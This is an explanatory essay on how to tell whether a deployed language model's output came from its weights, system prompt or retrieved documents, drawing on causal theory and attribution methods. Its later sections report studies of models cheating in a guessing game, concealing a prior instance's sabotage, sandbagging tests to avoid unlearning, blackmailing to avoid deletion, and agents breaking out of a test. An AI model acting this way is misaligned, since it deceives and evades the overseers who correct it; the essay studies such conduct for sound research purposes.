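# Which factor caused a deployed AI model's output: the weights, the system prompt or the retrieved context

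## The parts of a deployed model and the question of cause

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies deploy these models in products such as help desks, search engines and coding tools. The company usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question, and the product often also runs a search and adds the documents it finds. When the product gives a wrong or harmful answer, someone has to work out what caused it. The usual candidates are the weights that the developer set in training, the system prompt, and the retrieved documents.

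Users face the same question. *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a study of how models report the sources of their own answers, begins with a person who wants to know whether a model used the document supplied to it or its existing knowledge. In most cases both contribute, because a document has no effect without a model trained to read it, and a model that can read is usually influenced by the text it is given. It therefore helps to list all the factors first, and then to be clear about what kind of answer is needed.

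### What produces an output

The weights, W, are the numbers that training fixes; they determine how the model turns any input into probabilities for what comes next. The system prompt, S, is the standing text that the developer or the operator (the business running the product) places before the user's message. Retrieved context, R, is whatever documents, search results or tool outputs the product inserts into the input while the model is answering. U is the user's message and N is chance, the random part of the procedure. Write Y for the output, and the whole thing is

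Y = f(W, S, R, U, N)

where f stands for the procedure that combines the parts, including the ordinary code that assembles the input. That code deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It settles the order of the pieces, how many search hits go in, and what to drop when the text runs too long. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations short and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

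The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the assembled input and the weights, it computes a score ℓ(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. A fixed formula converts these scores to probabilities, p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σᵤ exp(ℓ(u)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sampler draws one token according to those probabilities, the code adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes new scores. This repeats until the sampler draws an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. Early draws can constrain the rest of the answer. For example, once the text contains "You have 60", "days" is very likely to follow.

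The randomness in this process can be separated from everything else. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives every token v in the vocabulary its own random number g(v), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and selects the token with the largest total ℓ(v) + g(v). This selects each token with probability exactly p(v). Once the random numbers are fixed, each selected token is, in the formulation of *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), a deterministic function of the prompt, the model and the noise, so the noise N can be written as one more input to f.

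N also includes variation that remains when random sampling is turned off, so a hosted model can still answer the same request differently on different occasions. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's finding that the main cause is server load. The server processes requests in batches whose size changes with traffic, and the batch size slightly changes the results of the arithmetic. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Engineers can remove this variation. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that the serving software SGLang now accepts a seed with each request, which makes even randomly sampled output repeatable, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

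The formula does not show that its inputs depend on each other. In a simple product, the code searches with the user's own words, so R depends on U. In a more autonomous product, the model writes the search itself. It generates a message addressed to a tool, the tool's response goes into the conversation, and the model runs again. R then depends on W, S and N as well as U. A new model version could therefore produce a worse output because it wrote a worse search and retrieved a worse page, even if an older version would have misread that page in the same way.

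### Who controls which part

Different people control these parts, and that is much of the reason anyone cares which one was the cause.

The developer that trains the model controls the weights, W. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior it intends for its Claude models, plays a crucial role in training them, but that training is difficult and the models may not always behave as intended. An operator who rents a model over the internet chooses the version and normally cannot change the weights.

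S often has more than one author. *Position is Power* (2025) gives an example in which the developer's layer makes the model a helpful assistant and the operator's layer then has it provide healthy recipes. Some products also let end users write a layer, but *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that this layer sits at the bottom, under instructions those users can't inspect or change. The same paper applies the term "system prompt" to rules that developers build in during training. Those rules are in the weights, so an investigator won't find them in the prompt text.

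The operator usually chooses the collection of documents the product searches, but other people may have written those documents, and anyone can write one on the open web. The user controls U, and no one controls N unless the operator has fixed a seed.

OpenAI ranks these sources in what it calls a chain of command. Its own rules come first, then the developer's instructions (OpenAI's word for the customer who builds on its model, here the operator), then the user's. Tool outputs have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. OpenAI revised the document that sets out this ranking in October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits and users steer within the limits set by both. The ranking covers which instruction should win a conflict,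 not which source caused an output. A retrieved page with no authority can still supply a fact that appears in the answer.

Users cannot see most of these parts, so the person who receives a bad answer is often the least able to say what caused it. Operators generally do not publish their system prompts, and most platforms instruct the model to conceal them, according to work cited in *From Bias to Positionality* (2026). Outsiders have reconstructed some system prompts from running systems.

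### A wrong answer about returns

In this invented example, an online shop runs an assistant on its website. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of boots, and the assistant answers 60 days, but the shop's policy is 30. The shop later finds that the search step had fetched an outdated returns page, which still gave the old 60-day period. The system prompt includes an instruction to answer firmly and never sound unsure. The shop had also just moved to a new version of the model.

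One team left the page up, another wrote the prompt, and an outside company trained the model. Each can truthfully say that the other two contributed to the output.

People who argue about a case like this are often answering different questions. One is whether a factor was causally relevant at all, meaning that some change to it, with suitable other factors held fixed, would have changed the output or its probability. This test is easy to meet. The weights meet it because random numbers in their place would have produced gibberish. The page meets it if a corrected page would have made 60 less likely. Whether the prompt meets it depends on what counts as the output. With a milder instruction, the model might have given the same number but added "please check before you post them". In that case, the instruction was relevant to the customer's misplaced confidence but not to the number.

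How much a factor contributed is a separate question, and a small measured contribution does not show that the factor was irrelevant. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines methods that score each passage in the input by its contribution to the answer. These methods can give a low score to a passage that supports the answer, because the weights hold the same information. The contributions of several factors also may not add up to a total that can be divided among them.

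The shop's manager probably wants to know which factor to name as the cause in the incident report, and answering either of the other two questions doesn't settle that. The weights are relevant to every answer the assistant has given, including the correct ones, so blaming them in the report for that reason alone would be useless.

### This answer, or answers like it

"The outdated page caused this answer" is a claim about one conversation, whereas "Outdated pages cause wrong answers" is a generalization that can mean several things. It could mean that some outdated page has at some time caused some wrong answer, which is nearly certain for any busy shop. It could also mean that every wrong answer was caused by an outdated page, or that every outdated page leads to a wrong answer, and both of these are nearly certain to be false. In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) restricted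 his theory to particular cases partly because generalizations of this form are so ambiguous.

For language models, the more useful general claim is about a rate. An investigator can keep W, S, R and U as they were, draw fresh noise many times, and measure how often the assistant answers 60, then correct the page and measure again. The difference between the two rates is the page's effect for this question and this setup.

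The customer got only one answer, though, generated with one set of random numbers. Would she have been told 30 if the page had been correct and the random numbers the same? *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this question from the one about rates. Its method infers random numbers that could have produced the model's actual text, makes the change, and generates again with those same numbers. If the original random numbers were saved, they don't need to be inferred. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, records the random numbers behind one text, changes the target score in the prompt, and reuses the numbers with the changed prompt.

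A replay of this kind does not fully settle what the answer would have been, because other ways of feeding noise into the sampler produce exactly the same probabilities but can give a different replayed answer. The Gumbel method follows a sensible convention: it keeps the token that was actually drawn as long as the change hasn't improved another token's odds against it. Few operators will have saved the noise, so in an ordinary investigation the evidence is about error rates, and investigators have to infer from them what caused the single answer. That inference is safe if correcting the page eliminates the error, but shaky if the error only becomes rarer, because the customer's answer might have been one of those that would have gone wrong anyway.

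### The match, the dry leaves and the fire

Someone drops a lit match on dry leaves and a fire starts. Without the match there would have been no fire, and without the leaves there would have been none either. Both are causally relevant, yet nearly everyone says that the match caused the fire. Philosophers call this causal selection: singling out one of several relevant factors as "the cause" and leaving the others as background. (The traditional version of the example has oxygen in place of the leaves. The philosopher James Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?* (2025), prefers leaves because experiments suggest that people do not count a factor as a cause at all when it is always present.)

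A long tradition holds that there is little to study in how people single out one cause among many. *Causal selection in context* recounts that John Stuart Mill denied in the nineteenth century that science has any ground for separating the cause of a thing from its conditions. Lewis wrote that people may pick out the causes that are abnormal, that are under human control, that they think good or bad, or that they just want to talk about, and he added, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." He wanted to know what it is to be one of the causes, whether or not people would single it out. His later essay on causal explanation takes the same approach, describing a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car.

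His attitude seems rather attractive in the shop's case. If the web team names the model as the cause and the model's developer names the page, it is natural to conclude that choosing "the" cause just shifts blame, and that an honest report would list all the factors without choosing one.

Woodward accepts that some causal judgments don't involve selection. How often people drink a poison doesn't affect how deadly it is or whether it killed a particular person. But he rejects the idea that selection is arbitrary. Experimenters find regular patterns in which factors people select, including an effect of how usual or permissible each factor was. The patterns also make sense if selection serves people's goals. Someone who wants to start a fire will probably find dry leaves already there, but lit matches are rare, so they need to supply a match. Someone who wants to prevent a fire can remove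 either factor, so the match is at least as good a target as the leaves. On this account, calling the match the cause tells the listener where to act. Woodward also considers other rationales, such as a balance between how necessary and how sufficient a factor was, and he doesn't claim that any of them fits all the data. People sometimes select a factor that their own goal gives them no reason to select, so the goal can be used to correct them.

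This makes "the cause" depend on who is asking, which Woodward doesn't find troubling. Once the goal is stated, whether an answer serves it is often an objective matter. If the shop wants the next customer to hear the right number of days, whether replacing the page would achieve that is a question of fact.

Some psychologists don't accept the separation this reply relies on. Morris and colleagues, whom Woodward quotes, treat "was it a cause?" and "how much of a cause?" as a single graded judgment, in which the color of a camper's shirt rates zero, the oxygen rates low and the match rates high. Woodward answers that people can't select among relevant factors without some way of telling which factors are relevant. That seems right for an investigator, who has to identify the possible causes before picking one. The evidence is a more serious limit, because it comes mostly from simple everyday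 stories in which each factor is either present or absent, and Woodward expressly sets scientific cases aside. A model's weights are never absent, so the shop would have to say which other weights it is comparing them with, most naturally those of the previous version.

*Causal selection in context* raises a different difficulty. It argues that in genetics, researchers' aims already depend on the kinds of causes their methods equip them to find. This challenges the view that investigators first fix an aim and the facts then determine which factor counts as the cause. Something similar could easily happen in the shop, where staff can edit a page in a minute but cannot edit the weights. They will tend to ask which of the things they can edit went wrong, which excludes the weights as a possible answer.

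## Testing a factor by changing it

The shop's staff can correct the returns page and ask the customer's question again. If the assistant now answers 30, they have some reason to think the page affected the answer. Interventionism is a theory of causation that starts from tests like this one. It holds that whether X is causally relevant to Y depends on what would happen to Y if somebody changed X from outside.

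Someone has to change the factor deliberately because records alone can be misleading. Suppose the shop only reads its logs and finds more wrong answers in conversations where the search retrieved the old page. Perhaps the search retrieves that page mainly for vague questions, which the assistant answers badly whatever it reads. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing a factor from changing it in the notation of *Causality* (2000). P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x, which is all the logs can show. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x, whatever its value would otherwise have been.

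Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) sets out the conditions for a change to X to count as an intervention for testing whether X affects Y. The change must determine X by itself, overriding whatever normally does. It must affect Y only through X, and it must not be correlated with anything else that affects Y by another route. The shop can break these conditions without noticing. If the web team corrects the page on the same afternoon the new model version goes live, either change could have improved the answer. If the corrected page is twice as long and pushes another document out of the input, the edit also affects the answer by removing that document.

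Woodward does not require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. Nobody at the shop can change the weights, but it can still be true that the assistant would have answered differently with other weights.

### Every change sets a contrast

Most factors can change in several ways, and each change compares the actual case with a different alternative. For example, a system prompt might tell the model to answer firmly and never sound unsure. An investigator could delete that instruction, replace it with the opposite ("say so when you are unsure"), or replace it with an unrelated line of the same length. The opposite instruction will probably have the largest effect, but some of that effect comes from the new instruction rather than from removing the old one.

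The same applies to documents. If the shop removes the returns page, the assistant has to rely on its other documents and whatever its weights contain about return periods, and it may well guess. If it guesses 60, removal shows no effect even though the assistant had used the page. To find out whether better upkeep would have helped this customer, the shop needs to swap in the corrected page, which gives the assistant the right number.

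A factor's effect can only be measured against a specific alternative, and the choice of alternative can change the result greatly. In 2026 Aditya and Gerson, two researchers in the MATS training program for AI safety, asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model put a warning about this into the email in 65% of runs. The researchers then kept the files the same and changed the recipient. The rate was 88% when the email was going to the company's board, 56% for a potential acquirer, 29% for a reporter and 11% for landlords. Sending the email to investors therefore raised the rate by 9 percentage points compared with the acquirer and by 54 compared with landlords, but lowered it by 23 compared with the board.

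In the same setup, deleting a prompt sentence about running in an automated workflow lowered the rate of warnings from 65% to 51%. Replacing the worrying content of the legal review with something mundane lowered it to zero, with or without the workflow sentence. The sentence therefore made a warning more likely only when the review contained something worrying.

Choosing a contrast is hardest for the weights. Replacing them with random numbers shows only that every output depends on them. The useful alternatives are weights that somebody might really have used, such as those of the previous version or a competitor's model. In the funding email test, DeepSeek v3.2 never gave a warning, so the files and instructions were not enough by themselves to cause one.

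Two versions from one family can differ just as sharply. Aditya and Gerson also ran a guessing game in which the model has to find a secret number using an unreliable hint tool, whose source code shows where the answer is stored. Kimi K2 Thinking opened the answer file in 76.8% of runs, while Kimi K2.5, the more capable model, did so in 6%. Some difference between the two sets of weights accounts for the gap, but swapping the models isn't enough to identify it, because the versions differ in a vast number of values at once and in the training that produced them.

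The developer can also make finer changes to the weights by retraining the model without some of its training data, training it further on new examples, or editing only some of the weights, such as those that seem to store one fact. These changes are closer to what a developer could have done differently, which is usually what people want to know when they blame "the model". Retraining, at least, is also far more expensive than editing a retrieved page.

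### Removing the input piece by piece

The prompt and the retrieved documents may contain hundreds of sentences, too many for an investigator to write a careful alternative to each. Leave-one-out automates the test by removing one part of the input, leaving everything else in place, and measuring the change in the output or its probability.

The usual procedure does not generate a new answer. It keeps the original response y and computes how probable that exact text is with and without part i of the input x:

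effect of part i = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without i)

The model produces a probability for each token of y given the tokens before it, and log p(y | x) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. If "60" had probability 0.8 with the returns page in the input and 0.1 without it, the page's score for that token is log 8, or about 2.1. An investigator can score the whole response, but scoring only the disputed words is often better because a long answer contains many tokens unrelated to the error.

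A document of 100 sentences needs 100 such removals. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the work by fitting a simple model of the language model's behavior, known as a surrogate. The method runs as follows:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences, and generate the response once with everything in place.
2. Make a few dozen masked versions of the context. Each one drops a random selection of the parts, on average about half of them.
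3. For each masked version, compute the probability p that the model gives to the original response, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). For a long response p is tiny, so this is practically the same as log p.
4. Fit a linear formula, b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, that predicts this number from the mask, where vᵢ is 1 if part i was present and 0 if it was missing. The fitting procedure (called LASSO) charges a penalty for every weight that is not zero, so it keeps only the parts that seem to matter.

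The coefficient wᵢ is then the score of part i, and is unrelated to the language model's weights. The penalty makes the saving possible. Most sentences in a long document don't affect a given answer, and if only a handful do, a few dozen masks can be enough to find them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got good results with 32.

Leave-one-out measures what a sentence adds to an otherwise complete context, whereas ContextCite measures what it adds on average when a random half of the other sentences is removed. The two results can differ a good deal if sentences depend on each other, as when one names the product and the next gives its return period.

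Researchers have since worked mostly on making the removal test faster and finding new uses for it. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates leave-one-out scores more than 300 times faster, partly by reusing computations and using a smaller model for some of the scoring. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the model's attention values to predict the effects of removal, so a new answer needs few or no removals. *SelfCite* (2025) uses the test as a training signal, rewarding a model for citing sentences whose removal would make its answer less likely. In all of this work, the removal test itself holds the language model's weights fixed and varies only the input. It can rank the returns page against the other retrieved documents, but it can't show whether last year's model would have handled the same page better.

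### When an edit changes more than intended

Deleting a sentence also shortens the text, moves everything after it and may leave a reference with nothing to refer to. Removing the policy from a prompt that ends "follow the policy above" makes the prompt strange, which can itself affect the output. Aditya and Gerson found that they rarely got an edit right at the first attempt. They would make a change for one purpose, then see from the model's reasoning that it had interpreted the change differently.

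One experiment tested whether a note's stated author affected what a model reported. During a math test, the model found a note from "a previous instance" of itself, which admitted making the questions too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. The model was then asked to report whether it had noticed anything suspicious. DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the researchers changed the note's author to a whistleblowing developer, concealment fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in the other models they tried. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that R1 was acting consistently with what it took to be its own earlier conduct.

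But the edit may have had an effect only because R1 found the note less believable when it came from a stranger. The researchers therefore counted how often R1's reasoning expressed doubt about the note. The figures were similar for the two authors, 12.2% and 16.6%, which makes this explanation unlikely. The note also ended with the line "I hope you understand why I did this." Removing this line reduced concealment considerably, so the effect of the author's identity depended partly on a plea for sympathy.

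Some side effects are unexplained. In a variant of the funding email, the company's product helps a government clear people from land it wants to build on, and the model gave a warning in 62% of runs. Adding a section that cited specific laws and declared the work legal lowered the rate to 46%. A vaguer section, which asserted that everything was lawful but cited nothing, lowered it to 33%. Aditya and Gerson don't know why the detailed section, which one would expect to be more reassuring, had the smaller effect. Someone who had tried only the vague section would have overestimated how much legality mattered.

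Measurement can also miss the effect of a change. *Prism*, a system that automates this kind of study, tried small changes to GPT-4.1's prompt in a well-known blackmail test. The changes led the model to threaten people indirectly, for example by getting an ally to do it. The test's scorer counted only threats that the model itself emailed to the victim, so the scores could have made a change of method look like an improvement.

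Edits to the weights are no more precise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues compared texts before and after several common techniques for altering a model's weights or internal states, and found considerable unwanted side effects. An edit meant to replace one stored fact can alter unrelated sentences. If such an edit removes an error, it may have done so by changing something other than that fact.

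### When the model writes its own search

When an assistant writes its own search query, upgrading the model can change both which documents it retrieves and how it reads them. The total effect of the upgrade includes both changes. The direct effect is the change in output when the documents stay the same.

Write w₀ for the old weights, w₁ for the new ones, r(w) for the documents that arrive when the model with weights w writes the search, and E(w, r) for the rate of wrong answers when that model reads documents r. Then

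total effect = E(w₁, r(w₁)) − E(w₀, r(w₀))

direct effect = E(w₁, r(w₀)) − E(w₀, r(w₀))

The effect by way of the search is E(w₀, r(w₁)) − E(w₀, r(w₀)), in which the old model reads what the new one fetched. Suppose the shop measures all four combinations and gets these invented figures:

| | Documents the old version fetched | Documents the new version fetched |
|---|---|---|
| Old version reads them | 5% wrong | 55% wrong |
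| New version reads them | 8% wrong | 58% wrong |

The upgrade raised the error rate by 53 percentage points. Only 3 of those points are a direct effect. The other 50 come from the new version's worse search results, with which the old version would have done almost as badly. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but they don't always, because a new version might misread documents that only it would fetch.

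The shop needs the total effect to decide whether to go back to the old version. The breakdown matters more for repairing the new one, since an instruction about how to phrase searches might fix nearly all of the problem. A team that tested the upgrade by feeding saved documents to both versions would have measured a 3-point difference and concluded that the new model was not the cause, while a team that looked only at the documents would have blamed the search index, which nobody had changed.

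This type of comparison is usually impossible in medicine, because a doctor can't give a patient a drug and have the patient's blood pressure respond as if there had been no drug. With software, someone can save the old version's search results and pass them to the new version. This is harder with agents that take many steps, because each result depends on what the agent did before. A saved reply to a command makes no sense if the new version never gave that command. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later essay from the same research group as Aditya and Gerson, suggests that another language model could make up plausible replies. That would keep the run going, but the substitute model's mistakes would affect the result.

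System prompts can act through the search too. "Answer firmly" probably doesn't change the query much, but "prefer official sources" certainly might.

### Rerunning the answer

The assistant might answer 60 in half of all runs and 30 in the other half. An engineer moves a comma in the prompt, which doesn't change these odds, and asks the question again. If the first answer was wrong, the second will be right half the time, and an engineer who tries the change only once could then mistake the comma for the cause.

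The usual way to guard against chance differences is to run each version many times and compare how often the output appears. This takes more runs than people tend to expect. With 100 runs of each version and rates near 50%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 10 points, and only differences above about 14 points are statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

To find out what the model would have told this one customer, an investigator has to change the page and reuse the same noise. In the Gumbel method, the noise is the set of random numbers added to the token scores before the model chooses the token with the highest total. Chatzi and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, showed that an operator who keeps these numbers can replay an answer with almost no extra computation.

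If nobody saved the random numbers used to sample the output, a method by Ravfogel and colleagues can recover a possible set from the text. Sampling a token amounts to adding a random number to each candidate's score and choosing the highest total. At each position, the method draws a total for the observed token from the distribution of winning totals, then draws totals for the other tokens, none of which may exceed it. Subtracting the model's original scores from these totals gives random numbers that would have produced the observed token. The investigator then changes the retrieved page, has the model compute new scores, adds the recovered numbers and checks which token has the highest total.

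Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and "60" had a probability of 90% with the old page and 20% with the corrected one. Any noise that still produces "60" with the corrected page would also have produced it with the old page. So out of every 90 cases like the customer's, 20 would have gone wrong anyway, and the chance that a correct page would have prevented the error is 70 in 90, or 78%. In the case of the engineer's comma, the replay returns the same answer every time, as it should.

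When more than two tokens are possible, the figures depend on the Gumbel convention. Longer answers raise a more practical problem, because each random number is tied to a position in the text. If the new answer has one extra word, everything after it is sampled with random numbers that originally applied to something else, and the replay gradually becomes an ordinary rerun.

Random draws early in a run can matter a great deal. In the guessing game, Kimi K2.5 cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. Aditya and Gerson took the first paragraph of reasoning from one of these six and had the model continue from there 29 times. It cheated in 25. The weights, the instructions and the files were the same as before, so an investigator may have to explain why this run went wrong, when most didn't, by pointing to an opening paragraph that was produced by chance. This explanation is of little use in an incident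 report, except as a warning that one bad run may come from a setup that is usually fine.

### Model forensics and the dispute over o3

Aditya and Gerson call their field model forensics. It starts when someone catches an AI system doing something alarming, such as putting a bug into the code that monitors it. The act could come from a plan to escape oversight or from a misunderstanding, and the two causes need very different remedies.

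The researchers usually begin with a control to check whether the behavior needs the suspicious content at all. For the funding email, they replaced the legal review with a mundane one. They then read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to collect possible explanations. They test each explanation by changing the prompt or the files, and look for confirmation by a different method. For R1's concealment, they had the model rewrite any sentence of its reasoning that dwelt on the previous instance, and concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This was consistent with the earlier result from changing the author.

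Careful changes to the prompt and the environment tested explanations far better than anything else they tried. This fits other findings. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one of them, an experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The prompt had told the model to analyze what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. Removing that instruction lowered the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, which is still high, so the instruction can't be the only cause.

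Changing a factor by degrees is often more convincing than deleting it. In the guessing game, the hint tool initially pointed the wrong way 30% of the time. As the researchers made it more reliable, Kimi K2 Thinking's cheating rate fell steadily, reaching 8.1% when the tool was always right. A steady decline is hard to attribute to an accident of wording, and it suggests that the difficulty of playing honestly was a cause of the cheating.

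A single edit can also miss a factor that matters, so one edit with no clear effect isn't enough to rule a factor out. Changing the country in the funding email from Myanmar to Sweden at first lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. After the researchers had removed several of the other reasons for concern, including signs that the company was misrepresenting its business, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

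The most disputed result concerns sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. R1 was told that it was taking a test to see whether it could be deployed. A documentation file added that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, the developers would withhold it and make it unlearn arithmetic. R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, but in only 1% when low scores had the bad consequences instead, which rules out simple incompetence. In its reasoning, R1 repeatedly combined the sentence about deployment with the threshold and concluded that the user wanted a low score, which suggests that it was not trying to preserve itself.

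In a companion piece on designing such tests, Gerson and Aditya describe two sets of changes meant to clarify the user's intentions without forbidding low scores. The first removed the sentence about deployment, added more documentation, and marked the passage on consequences as for developers only. The second moved that passage into a log of past changes and noted that models weren't supposed to see it and that the policy still applied. R1's sandbagging fell to 6.5% and 4.2%, respectively. When the researchers applied the changes to OpenAI's o3, its sandbagging fell from 31.6% to zero. They concluded that confusion had caused all the sandbagging in both models.

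That directly challenged OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint project with the evaluation company Apollo Research, which had reported covert behavior in o3 consistent with scheming, meaning the hidden pursuit of the model's own aims. One of the researchers behind that work objected publicly, arguing that some combination of edits can make almost any misbehavior disappear, and that treating this as proof of confusion would excuse every bad act. The researcher also presented data from a broader set of tests. With a bare prompt that did not mention deployment, o3 still showed an accuracy gap of 10.6 percentage points when the documentation contained its usual threat. There was no significant gap when the consequence was trivial, such as an update to a spreadsheet.

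The forensics researchers replied that they had not searched for an edit that worked, but had designed the changes for R1 and applied them to o3 once, without modification. They accepted, however, that the new data answered their main objection to the earlier tests, and said their sweeping sentence about o3 was an oversight.

The critic's argument is stronger in the case of o3. The edits showed that something about the unclear wording affected sandbagging in that setup. They couldn't show that the threat was irrelevant, because a model might sandbag only when it faces a threat and also has an ambiguous instruction to use as an excuse. Removing either one would then bring the rate to zero. Testing whether the threat matters requires changing it while the ambiguity is absent, which is roughly what the broader tests did. The critic claimed only that some of o3's sandbagging came from wanting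 to be deployed, so confusion could still have caused much of the rest.

An investigator can also keep editing a prompt until the model misbehaves. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Aengus Lynch, who led Anthropic's study of blackmail, describing how he closed off a model's harmless options by adding lines to the prompt, such as a note that the chief executive was on a plane. The UK's AI Security Institute had complained that many studies of this kind lack hypotheses and control conditions. The same complaint applies to an investigator who keeps editing until a model looks innocent. Writing down the edit and the expected result before running the test would address much of this problem, and using edits designed for one model on another, as with o3, is a step towards that.

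### What access each test needs

Most of these tests are cheap for somebody and impossible for somebody else:

| Test | What the investigator needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a prompt line | The full prompt, and the same model version to run | The operator |
| Swap a document | The documents as they were when the model read them | The operator, if it saved them |
| Leave-one-out, ContextCite | The model's probability for a text chosen in advance | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
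| Replay with fixed noise | The scores for every token at every step, and the noise or a way to infer it | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Exchange the model version | Both versions in working order | The developer, and the operator until the old version retires |
| Retrain without some data | The training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power | The developer |

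The shop can run the first two tests in an afternoon if it kept a record. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the message history and a snapshot of the files as the minimum for reproducing an incident, but notes that these may not be enough if the model used live outside services. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework from 2025, calls for activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. It sorts possible causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as hostile instructions in a retrieved page, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. Logs would help most with the contextual factors. A misunderstanding is more an intermediate step than a separate cause, since it results from particular weights processing a particular input, and changing either might prevent it.

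Finding out why the weights are as they are requires the developer's cooperation. On July 28, 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into another company's systems, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, set out what such an investigation should involve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. It also wants them to get complete transcripts or the environments themselves, and to be able to interview staff and search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to see how often similar incidents occurred during training. For the deepest investigations, METR recommends ablations of the training data, in which the developer leaves out part of the data and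 observes how the resulting model behaves.

A search of the training data may reveal that a model cheated thousands of times in training and was rewarded for it. That would strongly suggest that those episodes contributed to the behavior, but it can't show that the model would have behaved well without them. Retraining the model without those episodes can test this. It is an intervention in Pearl's and Woodward's sense, and it tests a change that a developer could make. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

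Outside investigators have so far had much less access. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's inquiry, limited it to one week of an incident that lasted two months, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The researchers used AI models to help analyze the agents' actions, but METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the agents' own reasoning often misled these models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to admit outside evaluators for longer stays. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says that its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including observing training, but concedes that nobody has yet settled the standards for access and reporting.

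## When the weights and the context would each have been enough

The tests so far all rely on a change in the output, so they can miss a factor when another would have produced the same output without it. Suppose the shop offered 60 days for many years before it shortened the period, and the model's training text included dozens of copies of the old policy. The weights alone would then be enough to produce the answer 60. The outdated page would be enough too, because a model that had never seen the policy would get the figure from it.

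The assistant still answers 60 if staff delete the page, and also if they restore the page but run an older model version that never learned the figure. Under the simplest test of causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, a factor is a cause only if the output would not have occurred without it. By that test, neither the page nor the weights caused the answer, even though nothing else in the example could have supplied the number.

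In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) uses the term redundant causation for cases like this, where several things happen and any one of them alone would have caused the effect. The textbook example is two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same instant. Because this requires a coincidence, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim concluded that such cases are very improbable. Schaffer answers that they are common wherever something connects the redundant parts, as with the two halves of one large rock, when each would have broken the window. The shop's case is like the large rock, since the page and the training text are copies of the same old policy. Any well-known fact is likely to appear in both the training text and the search results, so redundancy should be common in deployed models.

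### Halpern's three conditions

The computer scientist Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition of actual cause (a cause of one particular outcome) that is meant to handle redundancy. It starts from a small model of the case. Let K be 1 if the weights hold the 60-day figure and 0 if they don't. Let R be 1 if the old page is in the input, and Y be 1 if the answer is 60. Then

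Y = max(K, R)

which means that the answer is 60 if at least one of the two is present. In the customer's conversation, all three variables are 1.

A candidate cause X can be one factor or several together. X having the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X really had the value x, and the outcome really occurred.
2. There is another value x′, and some set of other variables (possibly none), such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ while those other variables kept their actual values.
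3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the main test. It lets an investigator hold other variables fixed while changing X, but only at the values they actually had. The third condition excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, the page and the customer's "hello" would together count as a cause whenever the page alone did.

The page alone fails the second condition. Setting R to 0 leaves Y at 1 because K is still 1, and freezing K only holds it at 1. The weights alone fail for the same reason. If K and R both change to 0, Y becomes 0, so the pair meets the second condition with nothing frozen. Neither member meets it alone, so the pair also meets the third condition. The pair is therefore the cause of the answer, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause. He thinks people often mean these parts when they speak of "causes" in ordinary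 speech.

The shop can use the pair as a repair list, because changing both the weights and the page would prevent the wrong answer, while changing only one would not. A team that deletes the page and closes the ticket has left the weights unchanged.

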